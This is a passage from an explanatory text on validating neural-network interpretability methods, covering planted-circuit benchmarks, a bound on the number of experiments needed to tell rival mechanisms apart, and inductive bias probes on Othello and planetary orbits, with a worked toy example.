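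Different model classes can share a bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, just as when an explainer and its target share one. For example, linear models and GAMs both lack interactions, so in either class, interventional SHAP would give a job the same attribution with or without a clean record, even if the lender required both.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers can check an explainer on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, the compiler behind Shi and colleagues' two synthetic circuits, turns a program into transformer weights. But compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers to contain a known circuit. The training procedure rewards a network when swapping its activations has the effect expected from the chosen algorithm, and prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the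 output. The resulting networks keep Tracr's circuits but are more realistic than compiled ones.

A method could pass a test with one planted circuit by reporting that same circuit for every network that performs the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses this by planting different mechanisms for one task. It learns several transformer programs, reads them to confirm that they differ, and trains networks of various sizes to implement each one. A good method should distinguish networks that run different programs and match those that run the same program, even when their sizes differ.

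A method's failure on a planted network is better evidence of how it will perform on real networks than its success is. If a method can't find a mechanism in a network built around that mechanism, there is little reason to trust the method on a language model. But success may depend on features that real networks lack. Gupta and colleagues' training suppresses influence from outside the circuit, which removes the backup pathways that make real circuits ambiguous. The training also uses activation swaps, so it may favour methods that search for mechanisms by swapping activations, just as GAMs did best on outcomes generated by the same kind of GAM.

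### Experiments on which the rivals disagree

When two explanations fit all the evidence so far, the analyst needs an experiment for which they predict different results. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, calculate how many trials this takes. Let α be the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, and let D* be the average information per trial that separates the target from the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false. With the best choice of experiments:

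average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. He and colleagues give the example of two small networks, one with feedback and one without, that have the same output probabilities for every input. Observing inputs and outputs therefore provides no evidence about which network is which. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

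The work needed to test a claim depends on how close its nearest rival is, and a claim can hold by a wide margin and still have a close rival. This matters for claims about the smallest circuit that passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the best pair of attention heads succeeds on 90.1% of swaps, a tiny change in the network would change the size of the smallest circuit. Near the threshold, simple estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time.

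He and colleagues instead keep testing a claim until the data are 1/α times more probable under an average over all mechanisms than under the best mechanism that contradicts the claim. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, this method established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and about nine in ten required an amount of testing within the range predicted in advance.

The guarantee covers only the exact claim tested. Even if two heads are sufficient, another pair may be too. For GPT-2 small, the search also covered only the 14 most influential heads. Sometimes the necessary experiment can't be run. Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic if the two always change together.

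### Training the target on new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, measure the target's own inductive bias with an *inductive bias probe*, which uses the network's predictions rather than its activations. The analyst proposes a set of states that the network might use, such as the possible positions of the discs in Othello, and gives each state a random label, 0 or 1. For each of 100 such sets of labels, the analyst trains a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs and records its predictions on other inputs.

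If the network generalises from the proposed states, two move sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score these properties separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 treats identical states alike but never distinguishes different ones.

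The tests used Othello and a simpler task in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The table compares networks that started from random weights with networks first trained to predict the next move.

| Network | Earlier training | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
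| LSTM | next move | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | none | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | next move | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves clearly pushed the LSTM towards the true states on the line. In Othello, it left the transformer's score for identical boards almost unchanged and made the transformer less likely to tell different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues partly explain this by showing that, in all five architectures they tested, predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same legal moves. The networks may therefore group boards by what matters for predicting the next move.

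This is compatible with the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT stores the board and uses it to choose moves, because a network can store information without relying on it when it learns something new. The test also avoids the dispute over whether to label a disc "black" or "mine", since it depends only on whether two boards are the same. But random labels would penalize a network that used the board perfectly but was biased toward smooth functions, because it would give similar predictions for boards that differ by one disc. The Othello inputs were also limited to openings of at most ten moves.

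In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. When they then trained it to predict gravitational forces, it did poorly. A search for formulas that matched its force predictions returned a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

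Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices in the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training inputs, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original result therefore applies to one combination of architecture, input coding and context length, and does not show that transformers in general cannot learn Newton's law.

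An inductive bias probe can test only states that the analyst has thought of, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The probe also changes the network's weights, so it measures how the network learns and gives only indirect evidence about what the network computed before the probe.

### The six rows again

Suppose the analyst has run the target network on only the six recorded rows, and the rival explanations are "bit 1" and "majority".

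| Test | Can it tell the rules apart? |
|---|---|
| Null models, scored on the six rows | No |
| Agreement across classes | No |
| Planted networks | No, but they expose the method's blind spot |
| Inductive bias probe | It gives indirect evidence |
| Running the target on 011 or 100 | Yes |

Both explanations fit all six rows, so a null model can only show how surprising each fit is. If the nulls are Boolean functions drawn uniformly at random, single-question trees and votes each fit 1/8 of them perfectly. If the nulls are three-input perceptrons with uniform weights and inputs of −1 and +1, trees fit 7/8 of them perfectly and votes fit only 7/24. The majority explanation now looks more impressive, even though the target is the same and these perceptrons compute "bit 1" more often than "majority".

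Agreement between models is no better as a test. A single-question tree, a deeper greedy tree, an unpenalised linear model and a ridge model all rank bit 1 first on the row 111, with the other two bits tied. Their reliability score is a perfect 1, and it would still be 1 if the target computed majority, because all four models are fitted to the same six answers.

The analyst builds two planted networks, one that computes "bit 1" and one that computes "majority", and records the same six rows from each. The single-question tree returns "bit 1" for both networks, and the vote returns "majority" for both. This proves that neither method can tell the two rules apart using these rows, but it doesn't show which rule the original target computes.

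In an inductive bias probe, the analyst gives 000, 001 and 010 one random label and 101, 110 and 111 another, trains a copy of the target model on them, and checks which label it predicts for 011. The "bit 1" rule puts 011 in the first group, while the "majority" rule puts it in the second. If many copies predict the second group's label, that favours majority, but the architecture alone might produce the same result. Repeating the test from random weights would show how much of the tendency comes from the architecture.

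The direct experiment needs far fewer runs. Suppose each recorded answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and the analyst accepts a 5% chance of choosing the wrong rule. Each run on 011 provides about 2.65 units of information (in natural logarithms) for distinguishing the two rules, so the bound from He and colleagues is about 1.1 runs on average. For rows chosen uniformly at random, the bound is about 4.5 runs, because only a quarter of the rows are informative. The six recorded rows do not help distinguish the rules, so their D* is zero. An analyst with the network can run it on 011 immediately, but one with only a dataset must wait for such a case to occur.
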